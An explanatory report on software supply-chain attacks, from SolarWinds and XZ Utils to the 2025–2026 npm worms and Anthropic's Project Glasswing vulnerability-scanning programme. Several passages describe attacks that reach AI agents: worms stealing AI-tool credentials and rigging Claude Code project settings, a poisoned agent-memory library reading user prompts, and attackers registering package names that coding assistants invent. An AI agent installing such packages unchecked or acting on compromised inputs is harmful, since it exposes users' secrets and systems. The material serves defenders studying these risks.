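The attack on SolarWinds appears to have cost far more than the one on XZ Utils. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate hearing that his company's engineers believed, from the work they had seen, that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had taken part. Nobody outside the Russian service can check this figure, and Microsoft, whose own customers were among the victims, has some reason to make the attacker sound formidable. One capable programmer with a few extra email accounts could have done the visible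 work on XZ Utils. If that person worked on it full time for the 28 months between the first contribution and the hidden code, at £100,000 a year, the labour cost about £230,000. A thousand engineers at the same salary would cost more than that every working day.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Smith's estimate covers the whole campaign, including the break-ins at dozens of victims after they received the update. The XZ attackers lost their access before any known break-in. To use it, they would have needed people to decide which servers mattered and search them. Still, gaining a trusted position probably took far fewer resources at XZ, where the attackers mainly needed patience and useful contributions.

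Varian's model, in which the party with the most to gain should pay to protect the weak party, fits the XZ case well. Companies with far more to lose than Collin relied on his program, which he maintained unpaid. Paying for a second trustworthy maintainer in 2022 would have cost them little and removed the main argument for promoting Jia Tan. Money alone would not have been enough, though, since SolarWinds had paying customers and thousands of staff, and the intruders still stayed in its network for almost two years.

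Both attacks got past many downstream defences at once. A firewall that lets approved updates through will also let through a malicious update that has been approved. Marco Rubio, the Senate committee's vice chairman, observed that the SolarWinds attackers had used the security profession's own advice about patching to harm those who followed it. In the weakest-link model, up to 18,000 networks had separate protections, and one supplier's compromised build disabled part of each.

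But the attack did not disable every defense. Cutting an Orion server off from the internet was an ordinary precaution, and it kept the attackers out even where the altered update was installed. This segmentation was an independent second layer of defense, and it protected customers whether or not they knew about the attack. Few customers seem to have thought hard about such risks beforehand. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites an earlier review in which none of 23 federal agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk.

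Waiting before installing updates would have helped against the XZ attack but much less against SolarWinds. A server owner who waited five weeks before installing each release would have avoided the XZ attack, and Linux's practice of moving software gradually from test editions to stable ones offers similar protection. To avoid Orion's altered updates, the owner would have had to wait until December. Waiting that long leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched for months, which is probably the larger danger for most organisations.

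The two attacks also require different fixes at the supplier. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate login details, and compares the results. Giving one administrator access to all three would remove most of the protection. Comparing builds would not have caught the XZ attack, because three builds of the same malicious release would be identical. Comparing the packaged release with the public source code would have shown a difference, but Cox notes that packaged releases normally contain some extra files, so the difference alone would not have seemed suspicious.

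The Russian service also had ways in other than SolarWinds. CISA found cases in which the same attackers seem to have got in by guessing passwords or using badly protected administrator accounts, and some of the victims did not use Orion. If SolarWinds had been perfectly secure, some of the best-protected targets might have escaped, but the campaign would have continued.

GAO judged that the SolarWinds attackers were mainly spying but had the ability to carry out "far more destructive operations". Rubio accepted that a disruptive attack on this scale could have caused mass chaos, but objected that these were "not the facts that are in front of us". Both points matter in deciding what is tolerable. The nation survived a large theft of information partly because the attackers wanted only information.

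### Who found the attacks

Outsiders found both attacks. FireEye was a SolarWinds customer, and Freund was a Debian user with no role in XZ. SolarWinds itself had failed to notice the intruders for almost two years, and Collin had no time to look. These cases support the idea that detection has a best-shot structure, in which one alert observer can be enough to warn everyone.

Luck played a larger part in the XZ discovery. Freund happened to be measuring small delays on a test edition of Linux, and a more careful attacker would have caused no delay. But he might not have been the last chance to stop the attack. Red Hat's testers had been seeing memory errors from XZ since 4 March, and Jia Tan had to rush out a misleading fix. On 5 March, developers who knew nothing of the attack accepted a change that would have removed the connection between XZ and SSH. Without Freund, the hidden code might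 have reached some stable editions and then become useless as the change spread. The "large-scale security catastrophe" that The Intercept (2024) credits him with averting might have happened by then.

FireEye relied less on luck in detecting the attack, because it had trained investigators and routinely followed up dull alerts. The luck was mainly that the attackers chose to break into a company that did this. Even so, they had been in its network for "several months" before it found them, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

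Two other security companies had already encountered the same attack. Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* reports that the group broke into an American think tank, a client of Volexity, three times, the last time through Orion in July 2020. Volexity suspected the Orion server but could not fully explain the breach, so it did not report it to SolarWinds (quoted in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails*, 2020). Palo Alto Networks (2020) blocked an attempt on one of its own Orion servers and "thought this was an isolated incident". With a shared register of unexplained Orion incidents, the companies might have connected these cases months earlier. A company that detects an attack can protect others only if it shares what it saw, and Mandia told the House that companies hesitate to do so because they fear lawsuits and falling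 share prices.

We can't infer from two discoveries how many similar attacks nobody has found. Every publicly known attack is one that somebody caught, so the fact that outsiders caught all the famous ones proves nothing. If defenders eventually find a share q of such attacks, there are on average (1 − q)/q undiscovered attacks for each one they find. That is one if q is a half, and nine if q is a tenth. The discoveries of SolarWinds and XZ Utils are compatible with either value.

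The near-discoveries are limited evidence that such attacks are hard to hide. Three companies separately ran into the SolarWinds campaign, which suggests that somebody would notice most attacks that go on to enter dozens of well-guarded networks. But attacks that several companies run into are more likely to become public, so the known cases may make such attacks look easier to detect than they are. The inference is also weak for an attacker who alters a widely used program but uses the access against only five victims, or saves it for a war. Even in the SolarWinds case, GAO warned that the attackers might still have undiscovered access to some victims' networks.

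### What AI would make cheaper

Neither attack seems to have needed AI. The SolarWinds attackers worked in 2019 and 2020, before language models were much use to programmers, and Collin was already calling Jia Tan a co-maintainer five months before ChatGPT was released. The most obvious use of AI in a repeat of the XZ attack would be to run many false identities. Somebody had to write Jia Tan's contributions, answer emails and pose as at least two impatient strangers, and current models can do all of this.

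An AI model can let one person build trust in many software projects at once, although it cannot shorten the two years of apparent good conduct this may take. Suppose an operator working by hand can maintain two false contributors, each with a 5% chance of becoming a maintainer. The expected number of successes is 0.1. If models did the daily work for 100 contributors, each with the same chance, the expected number would be five. The attacker would also run a new risk, because 100 identities with the same habits are easier to connect, and the exposure of one could lead investigators to the rest.

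Collin had reason to trust someone who had done months of useful work, partly because few people would do so much for a bad purpose. When a model can do the same work for a few pounds, the work is much weaker evidence of good intentions. Projects may then have to rely on evidence that is still hard to fake, such as meeting in person or an employer who vouches for the contributor. This would shut out some honest volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous. AI could also relieve maintainers of routine work, so they need less help from strangers, although AI-written bug reports have been adding to their load.

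A documented case from 2025 comes close to this use of false identities. That August, the AI company Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the daily work of remote jobs at American technology companies. Employers who paid for the work and could inspect it had accepted these identities, which is good evidence that AI can help sustain a false technical identity. The main aim was to earn money for the North Korean state, so the case does not show that anyone has used such an identity to repeat what happened to XZ.

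AI could also do more of the work after an update has been delivered. The SolarWinds attackers could have pursued up to 18,000 customers but pursued fewer than 100. Orion's hidden code did not spread by itself, as the self-spreading packages of 2025 and 2026 did, so someone had to spend time on each further break-in. Mandia said that FireEye was not "a full-time job" for the intruders, who would spend a few hours in its network and then stay away for a week. AI agents could remove this shortage of labour, but attackers would still have a reason to limit their targets, because any victim might notice the attack. If each victim has an independent 1% chance of uncovering it, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 victims and over 99.99% with 1,000. Spies who want to stay hidden would therefore still choose few targets, though saboteurs who need only one day might attack every customer.

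Defenders' most promising use of AI is to read code that nobody has time to read. FireEye spent thousands of hours investigating before it found the code hidden in Orion, and it looked only because it already knew that something was wrong. A model that could examine every update this closely would give ordinary customers a check that only specialists could carry out in 2020. It would have to examine the finished files as well as the source code, since SolarWinds' stored source code was clean.

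There is some evidence that automated detection could have worked on SolarWinds' side. CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* describes running the tool that had altered Orion's build through a machine-learning model the company had shipped in September 2019, about five months before the attackers presumably made the tool. The model flagged it with high confidence. But CrowdStrike was testing its own product on a file already known to be malicious, and it gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters a great deal when attacks are rare. If one update in a million is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. The people who check the alarms would soon start dismissing them.

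Attackers can use the same AI reviewers to check their code before they release it. A model might have helped Jia Tan find and remove the memory errors and the half-second delay in XZ. It might also have saved Freund some of his weeks of puzzling. Defenders have one advantage, which is that they can re-examine old releases with each better model, because an attacker cannot take back code that thousands of people have already stored. These searches would also give the first real evidence of how many such attacks have gone unnoticed.

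## The npm package worms of 2025 and 2026

The attackers behind SolarWinds and XZ Utils each spent months or years getting into one supplier. A *worm*, a malicious program that spreads by itself, can use one supplier's credentials to get into the next. On 4 August 2026, the worm ChainDrop spread in under four hours from one developer's account to more than 400 software packages on npm, the largest public registry of reusable code.

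### One package brings in many others

npm is both an online registry and the tool that developers use to install code from it. Most of the code is in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs the registry, which held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025). Anyone can publish there. A package for drawing charts may need others for handling dates and colours, and these need still others. npm installs all of them automatically.

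*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), using data up to April 2018, found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Any of these packages could do harm, because even a package that only formats dates can read the same files as the program that uses it. More recent figures are larger, though they describe whole projects rather than single packages. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that the median GitHub project using npm depends directly on 11 packages and indirectly on another 150. The 150 rises to 848 when tools used only during development are included. Those tools matter here because the worms attack programmers' own machines.

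Some widely used packages get little attention. The package is-number, which checks whether a value is a number, gets about 69 million downloads a week. It has four contributors, and nobody had updated it for six years, according to *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025).

To release a new version, a maintainer needs a credential, such as a password or a *token*, which is a string of characters that a program can use instead of a password. When Zimmermann and colleagues studied npm, it had no systematic check of new code, so anyone with a maintainer's token could send code to everyone downstream. If each of 39 maintainers has an independent 1% chance of losing a credential in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 32%. This is a weakest-link structure, although a poisoned version harms only those who install it before somebody removes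 it.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that an attacker could spread malicious code to most npm packages by taking over a very small number of maintainer accounts. They also found that securing about 140 of the more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from stolen accounts.

### How the worms spread

On 8 September 2025, attackers tricked one maintainer into giving up access and poisoned 18 popular packages with code for stealing cryptocurrency. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that defenders dealt with the attack within hours. The security company Wiz estimated that the code still reached roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

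Unlike that attack, Shai-Hulud, which came a week later, spread by itself. When a developer or a company's build server installs a package carrying such a worm, the worm searches the machine for credentials. If it finds an npm publishing token, it adds itself to every package the token's owner can publish and releases new versions. Other developers install these, and some of them have tokens too. The packages still work normally, so nothing looks wrong.

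Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with a reproduction number, R, which here is the average number of publishers that each infected publisher infects. If eight publishers install a poisoned package before its removal, and the worm finds a usable token on a quarter of their machines, R is 2 and the outbreak grows until somebody stops it. If defenders halve both numbers, R is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one publisher reaches an average of two, including the first, before it dies out. A single careless maintainer can still start an outbreak, but defenders can contain it without protecting every maintainer.

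Researchers saw activity from the first Shai-Hulud worm over about 34 hours on 15 and 16 September 2025, and GitHub removed over 500 packages, according to Pulsedive's *NPM Compromise*. Shai-Hulud 2.0 followed in November. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count by the monitoring company Datadog of 796 affected packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads. This version was built to destroy files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. How often it did so is unclear.

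In May 2026, people claiming to belong to a group named TeamPCP published the worm's source code and invited others to modify it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Copycat campaigns followed. Even without an AI model, the published code lowered the skill an attacker needed, much as a model might.

### ChainDrop

ChainDrop began with the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a package for temporarily storing data. According to a timeline from the security company StepSecurity (Likhith, 2026, *ChainDrop npm Worm*), the poisoned version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC, and a user raised a public alarm at 10:17. npm began removing packages at 10:39, 64 minutes after the start, and keyv was back on a safe version by about 11:15. But the worm went on poisoning packages until at least 13:20. At 18:10, anyone who requested the latest version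 of two of the packages still got a poisoned one.

Reported package counts range from over 400 to over 1,300, mostly because some reports confuse packages with versions. One package can have dozens of versions, and the worm released poisoned copies of many old versions, as SecurityWeek noted. Microsoft counted over 400 packages. Likhith counted 2,212 versions of 444 packages, 11 of which belonged to the first maintainer and 433 of which the worm reached by itself. Integrity360, another security company, counted 2,251 versions of 452 packages.

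TechRadar's headline gives a figure of 1,300 packages, but the article quotes the security company Aikido as finding at least 868 packages across 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly refers to over 1,300 "package versions". The companies' counts also differ. Aikido found almost twice as many packages as StepSecurity but far fewer versions, so a later count alone can't explain the difference. The companies probably used different rules about what to include. The published counts support a figure between 400 and 900 packages, not 1,300.

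Download figures are an even poorer guide to the harm. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the combined figure for the affected packages. For keyv, StepSecurity's figure of 153.7 million a week works out at about 1.5 million in the 100 minutes before the package reverted. But that figure covers every version of keyv, and the poisoned one was 6.0.0. By default, npm projects accept only updates that keep the same first number, so a project on version 5 would not have moved to 6.0.0 automatically. Keyv probably had far fewer than 1.5 million exposed installs. Some of its sister packages were more dangerous in this respect, because their poisoned versions looked like minor updates.

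BTW Media points out that nobody knows how many installations succeeded or what they cost the victims. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in 10 environments. It also found 453 public collections of files, across five accounts, that matched the worm's way of storing stolen data. These are minimum figures, since no company can see every victim. An infected build server that holds the credentials for a company's cloud systems can also do more damage than a hundred infected laptops.

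Cleaning up was also risky, because ChainDrop could install a monitor that ran more of the attacker's code if the victim cancelled a stolen credential. Researchers cited in The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* therefore advised victims to remove the monitor before cancelling any credentials, which gives the attacker a little longer to use them.

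### MemOS and Tensorlake

The next two attacks hit software for AI agents. On 23 September 2026, attackers used a maintainer's GitHub account to compromise MemOS, a free program that gives agents a memory. Malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on npm and on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, according to the Chinese-language news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). The malicious program had functions for stealing publishing credentials and spreading, but three days later nobody had seen it spread. It ran when an agent started or consulted its memory, and it received the text of the user's current prompt, which might contain secrets.

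The next target was Tensorlake, which sells cloud services for running agents. On 8 October, a single version of its npm package, which had about 12,000 weekly downloads, carried a worm of the ChainDrop family. Researchers flagged it within minutes and npm removed it, according to Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026). The attackers had made their first malicious change to the project's public code a day earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). A reviewer could have stopped the release in that time.

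### Three roles for AI

There is good evidence that these attackers seek out AI tools. Several companies independently analyzed the code of the ChainDrop worm and agree on what it sought. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* lists credentials for Claude, Codex, Cursor, OpenAI and Gemini among those the worm collected. ChainDrop also changed project settings so that it would run again when a developer opened the project in Claude Code or in VS Code, a popular code editor. Unit 42 found that only the VS Code route worked in the sample it examined. Earlier, in June 2026, an attacker poisoned 141 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, in 45 minutes, according to Makari's *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*. An agent needs access to email, files and cloud accounts to be useful, so a machine that runs one tends to hold many credentials.

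The evidence that attackers use AI to write or disguise packages is much weaker. AWS attributes the poisoning of four packages (typo-crypto, debug, chalk and axios) between March 2025 and March 2026 to a group linked to North Korea, with medium confidence. In the same article, AWS says generative AI lets attackers produce thousands of lines of plausible code, with convincing documentation and invented maintainers, but it gives no example and does not connect this use of AI to the North Korean group. The claim is plausible, since current models write ordinary code well, but for now it is an assertion by a company that sells a tool to scan packages for malicious code.

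Two other signs of AI use are weak evidence. Live Bitcoin News reported that a worm in February 2026 contained a component for rewriting itself with an AI model, but its makers had switched this component off. ChainDrop recorded its changes to other people's code under the author name "claude", but anybody can enter any name, so this is no evidence that an AI wrote the worm. The choice of name suggests that the attackers expected changes by an AI to look unremarkable.

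Coding agents may also install poisoned packages without anyone checking. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article, gives figures from Bloom Security, which sells protection against this. Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and up to about 350 on a developer's. It also reports blocking one customer's agent from installing a package that was open to attack, though not one known to be poisoned. AWS adds that attackers register package names that coding assistants have made up, then wait for an assistant to recommend them again, but it names no victims. If agents do install far more packages than people would, they increase the number of installs before a poisoned package is removed, and so raise R, even when the attacker doesn't use AI.

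### What the registry changed

GitHub's main recommendation is to stop storing long-lived tokens. Under *trusted publishing*, a project's automated build proves its identity to npm and gets a short-lived credential, so a worm that searches a developer's laptop finds no npm token. npm can also attach *provenance*, a signed record of which source code and build produced a package.

ChainDrop's first 11 packages went out through trusted publishing with genuine provenance. The attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, changed the source code there, and let the project's own build publish the result. Provenance shows which commit (a recorded change to the code) went into a build, but Likhith notes that it "cannot prove the commit was authorized". SolarWinds' signature had the same limitation. For these projects, trusted publishing moved the weak link from the npm token to the GitHub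 account.

The later packages are stronger evidence for the reform. ChainDrop could spread with a stolen npm token only if that token could publish without a second login step, according to Elastic Security Labs. npm had reset all such tokens after a wave of attacks in May, as VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports, but by August the worm found enough of them to reach hundreds of packages. GitHub is now phasing them out, according to The Hacker News (2026). If it had finished before August, ChainDrop might have reached only a small fraction of those packages.

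Bloom Security found a flaw in trusted publishing itself. npm recognised a project by the name of its GitHub repository (where its code is kept) rather than by a permanent identity number, so anyone who took over a project's old repository name could pass as that project. The flaw left more than 1,500 packages open to attack, and GitHub fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. The packages had about 10 million downloads in total, less than a tenth of what keyv gets in a week. Robert's broader concern is that trusted publishing works only with a few large build services, which ties the registry's security to theirs. A flaw in one of those services could expose many packages at once.

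Version 12 of the npm tool, released on 8 July 2026, no longer runs the scripts in newly installed packages unless the user allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had announced the change a month earlier. ChainDrop relied on such scripts four weeks after the release, so the machines it infected during installation must have been using an older version or a different tool, or had permission to run the script. The change also does not block attacks like MemOS, whose malicious code did not need an installation script.

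GitHub also lists several measures that slow attackers down:

- Since May, maintainers can choose to have a person approve each release before it becomes public.
- Since June, important npm accounts can't publish for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code.
- Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's updating service, waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

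Waiting seems particularly effective against worms that researchers notice quickly. All 11 of ChainDrop's first packages were back on safe versions within nine hours, so a one-day delay would have protected users from them. npm has offered a delay since February 2026 but leaves it off by default, while pnpm, a rival tool, has imposed a 24-hour delay since April. Security companies' scanners can examine new releases immediately, so attacks can still be caught if everybody waits and fewer early victims raise the alarm. StepSecurity's scanner flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes. However, a package that behaves harmlessly while scanners test it could go undetected through a three-day wait, and AWS reports seeing such packages.

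Developers can also *pin* their packages, or accept only one exact version of each. A simulation by He and colleagues found that pinning the packages a project names directly does little against malicious updates, and increases exposure in projects with 498 or more packages in total. The pinned packages can still bring in new versions of others, and npm's method of choosing versions makes this worse. Coordinated pinning inside 100 chosen packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%, and by up to 75% if npm let packages pass all their pinned versions on to users. As with Zimmermann's 140 maintainers, effort at a few central points protects more people than the same precaution in thousands of separate projects.

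### Whether outbreaks became smaller or shorter

| Outbreak | Packages | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | over 500 | activity over about 34 hours |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | 796 | no comparable figure |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, April–May 2026 | over 170 by mid-May | several waves over weeks |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | 444 to at least 868 | removals began after 64 minutes and continued for over seven hours |
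| MemOS, September 2026 | a few | poisoned versions appeared over 3.5 hours |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | 1 | flagged within minutes |

Outbreaks did not clearly shrink up to August 2026. The count for Mini Shai-Hulud also leaves out a wave on 19 May that poisoned over 600 package versions, according to VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Detection and removal were fast by August, but ChainDrop kept spreading for more than two and a half hours after npm began removing packages. Deleting a poisoned package does not cancel the tokens the worm has already stolen.

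The two autumn outbreaks were much smaller, and the new defaults may have helped. But Tensorlake's package had less than a ten-thousandth of keyv's downloads, so far fewer publishers could have installed it before its removal, with or without the countermeasures. By then, researchers also knew the ChainDrop family. A better test would be the compromise of another package as popular as keyv after most developers have moved to npm 12.

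## Project Glasswing: finding flaws faster than they are fixed

ChainDrop used stolen credentials to poison packages, so it did not need to exploit flaws in them. But most programs also contain accidental flaws, and in 2026 AI models began to find these much faster than people could repair them. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so that they could repair important software first.

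Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic wanted to give these defenders a head start, and it withheld the model from the public because no AI company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

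In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way follows the same logic as protecting npm's 140 most important maintainers. Anthropic expected the head start to be short because it thought many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, a period that began in December 2026.

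### From 23,019 candidates to 75 fixes

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported the results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. By then, people had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 by trying to reproduce each flaw and judging its severity afresh. Six outside security firms did most of this work. The reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the other 4,450 resemble the ones assessed, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

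Anthropic estimated that by May it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. The 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, for which Anthropic relied on the model's own rating. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, more than the 455 reported flaws that maintainers had yet to fix.

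Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most of the reports were recent, and by convention maintainers have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

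In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it weird that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, suspected "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without providing details.

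Anthropic's public ledger partly answers the objection about trust. For each finding it lists a *hash*, a short code computed from the finding's text. Nobody can work out the finding from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that the two match. This prevents Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards, but it can't show that a finding matters. Schneier's point about the quality of rival models has some support. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, describes a case in which another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

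### The figures in November

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). We can use them to test Anthropic's first reason, lack of time. By November, all 1,596 reports from May were well past their 90 days. Even if all 629 fixes belonged to those reports, about 60% of them would still be unfixed. Some were surely false alarms or too minor to fix, and Anthropic may still be missing unannounced fixes, but lack of time no longer explains much of the gap.

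Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports a week, and the maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week. The share of reports that had led to a fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a fix also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of fixes, 217. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The higher figure better measures how many flaws have been fixed.

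VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. As Cornelißen points out, that rate applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed, or 17% of the total. It also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been overstated. The low count is weak evidence for that conclusion, because we would also expect it if the programme worked. Attackers should rarely be able to exploit flaws that users fix before attackers hear of them.

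### Who controls each step

A flaw stops being dangerous only after six steps, and different people control them.

| Step | Who controls it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | whoever runs the model | computing power |
| Verification | security firms, or the maintainer if the report is unchecked | expert time |
| Disclosure | the finder | the finder's capacity, and how many reports the maintainer can take |
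| Fix | the maintainer | the maintainer's time |
| Release | the maintainer, then companies that package the program for others | testing and update schedules |
| Installation | everyone who runs the program | staff, downtime, and knowing that the program is there |

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than the later steps, such as checking reports and writing fixes. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for security work, and that checking a report takes one hour and fixing a real flaw takes four. The volunteer can handle two real reports a week. If a better model sends ten, all of them real, the queue grows by eight a week. After half a year 208 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait two years if the volunteer takes them in order. If the model sends twenty a week, 468 are waiting after half a year, and the volunteer has still fixed only 52 flaws. A volunteer who checks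 every report on arrival fixes nothing even at ten a week, because the checks take all ten hours.

A faster finder can still help by showing which flaws are the most dangerous, so that the volunteer spends the ten hours on those, but only if its severity ratings are reliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If nine in ten findings are rated high or critical, the ratings hardly help a maintainer decide where to start.

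Anthropic has a backlog too, having reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports without human review to maintainers who sign up. Maintainers get the reports sooner, but the work of checking them shifts from paid security firms to the maintainers, many of whom are unpaid. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) restricts the service to established, critical projects and recommends it to those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That recommendation would not have covered XZ Utils in 2022, which was critical but had a single, exhausted maintainer who could not have kept up.

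Maintainers disagree about how good the reports are. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says that early AI reports were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. Anthropic had professional testers assess 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid.

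The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on a great many devices, had a worse experience. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that Mythos had produced five "confirmed" findings, of which only one minor vulnerability remained after hours of checking. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers later rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck's source is a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that Cornelißen could not view.

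Both results can be right. A tester may confirm that a program crashes on some strange input, while the maintainer knows that no attacker could supply that input. Anthropic counts such a finding as real, but the maintainer considers it an ordinary bug and may need an hour to work that out. Since 26 October, the curl project has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the maintainers work, but it also lets attackers read those reports.

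### Firefox, companies and volunteers

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had none of these handovers. Its own staff could check, repair and release, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most users did not have to do anything. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how its team used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. But the team had worked around the clock since February, and Mozilla warned others that they might have to "reprioritize everything else", which someone who maintains a program in the evenings after work can't do.

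Companies that repair their own code are also much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing a customer's own programs, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. The open-source scans had led to 97 fixes in total by then. Anthropic says the companies are faster because they don't have to go through disclosure to volunteers. But the 2,100 figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and doesn't show how severe the flaws were, so some of the difference may come from flaws that were easier to fix.

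Cornelißen's own scanning service is evidence that volunteers can keep up under better conditions. It reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's average of seven and a half, so volume alone doesn't explain the difference. Cornelißen credits checking, since his service verifies every finding and attaches a demonstration before a maintainer sees it. This explanation serves his interests, and he may have picked more responsive projects, but it fits what Arapov liked about good reports.

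If fixing flaws is the bottleneck, funding should go towards repairs. At its launch, Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but the credits do not pay maintainers to review those patches. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. That would be almost $8,000 for each of the roughly 4,500 reports still without a fix, which is probably enough for most repairs if qualified people are available.

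Red Hat has taken the more direct route of fixing flaws itself. Poireault (2026) described this work in October in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. For comparison, maintainers had fixed 629 of Anthropic's findings by early November.

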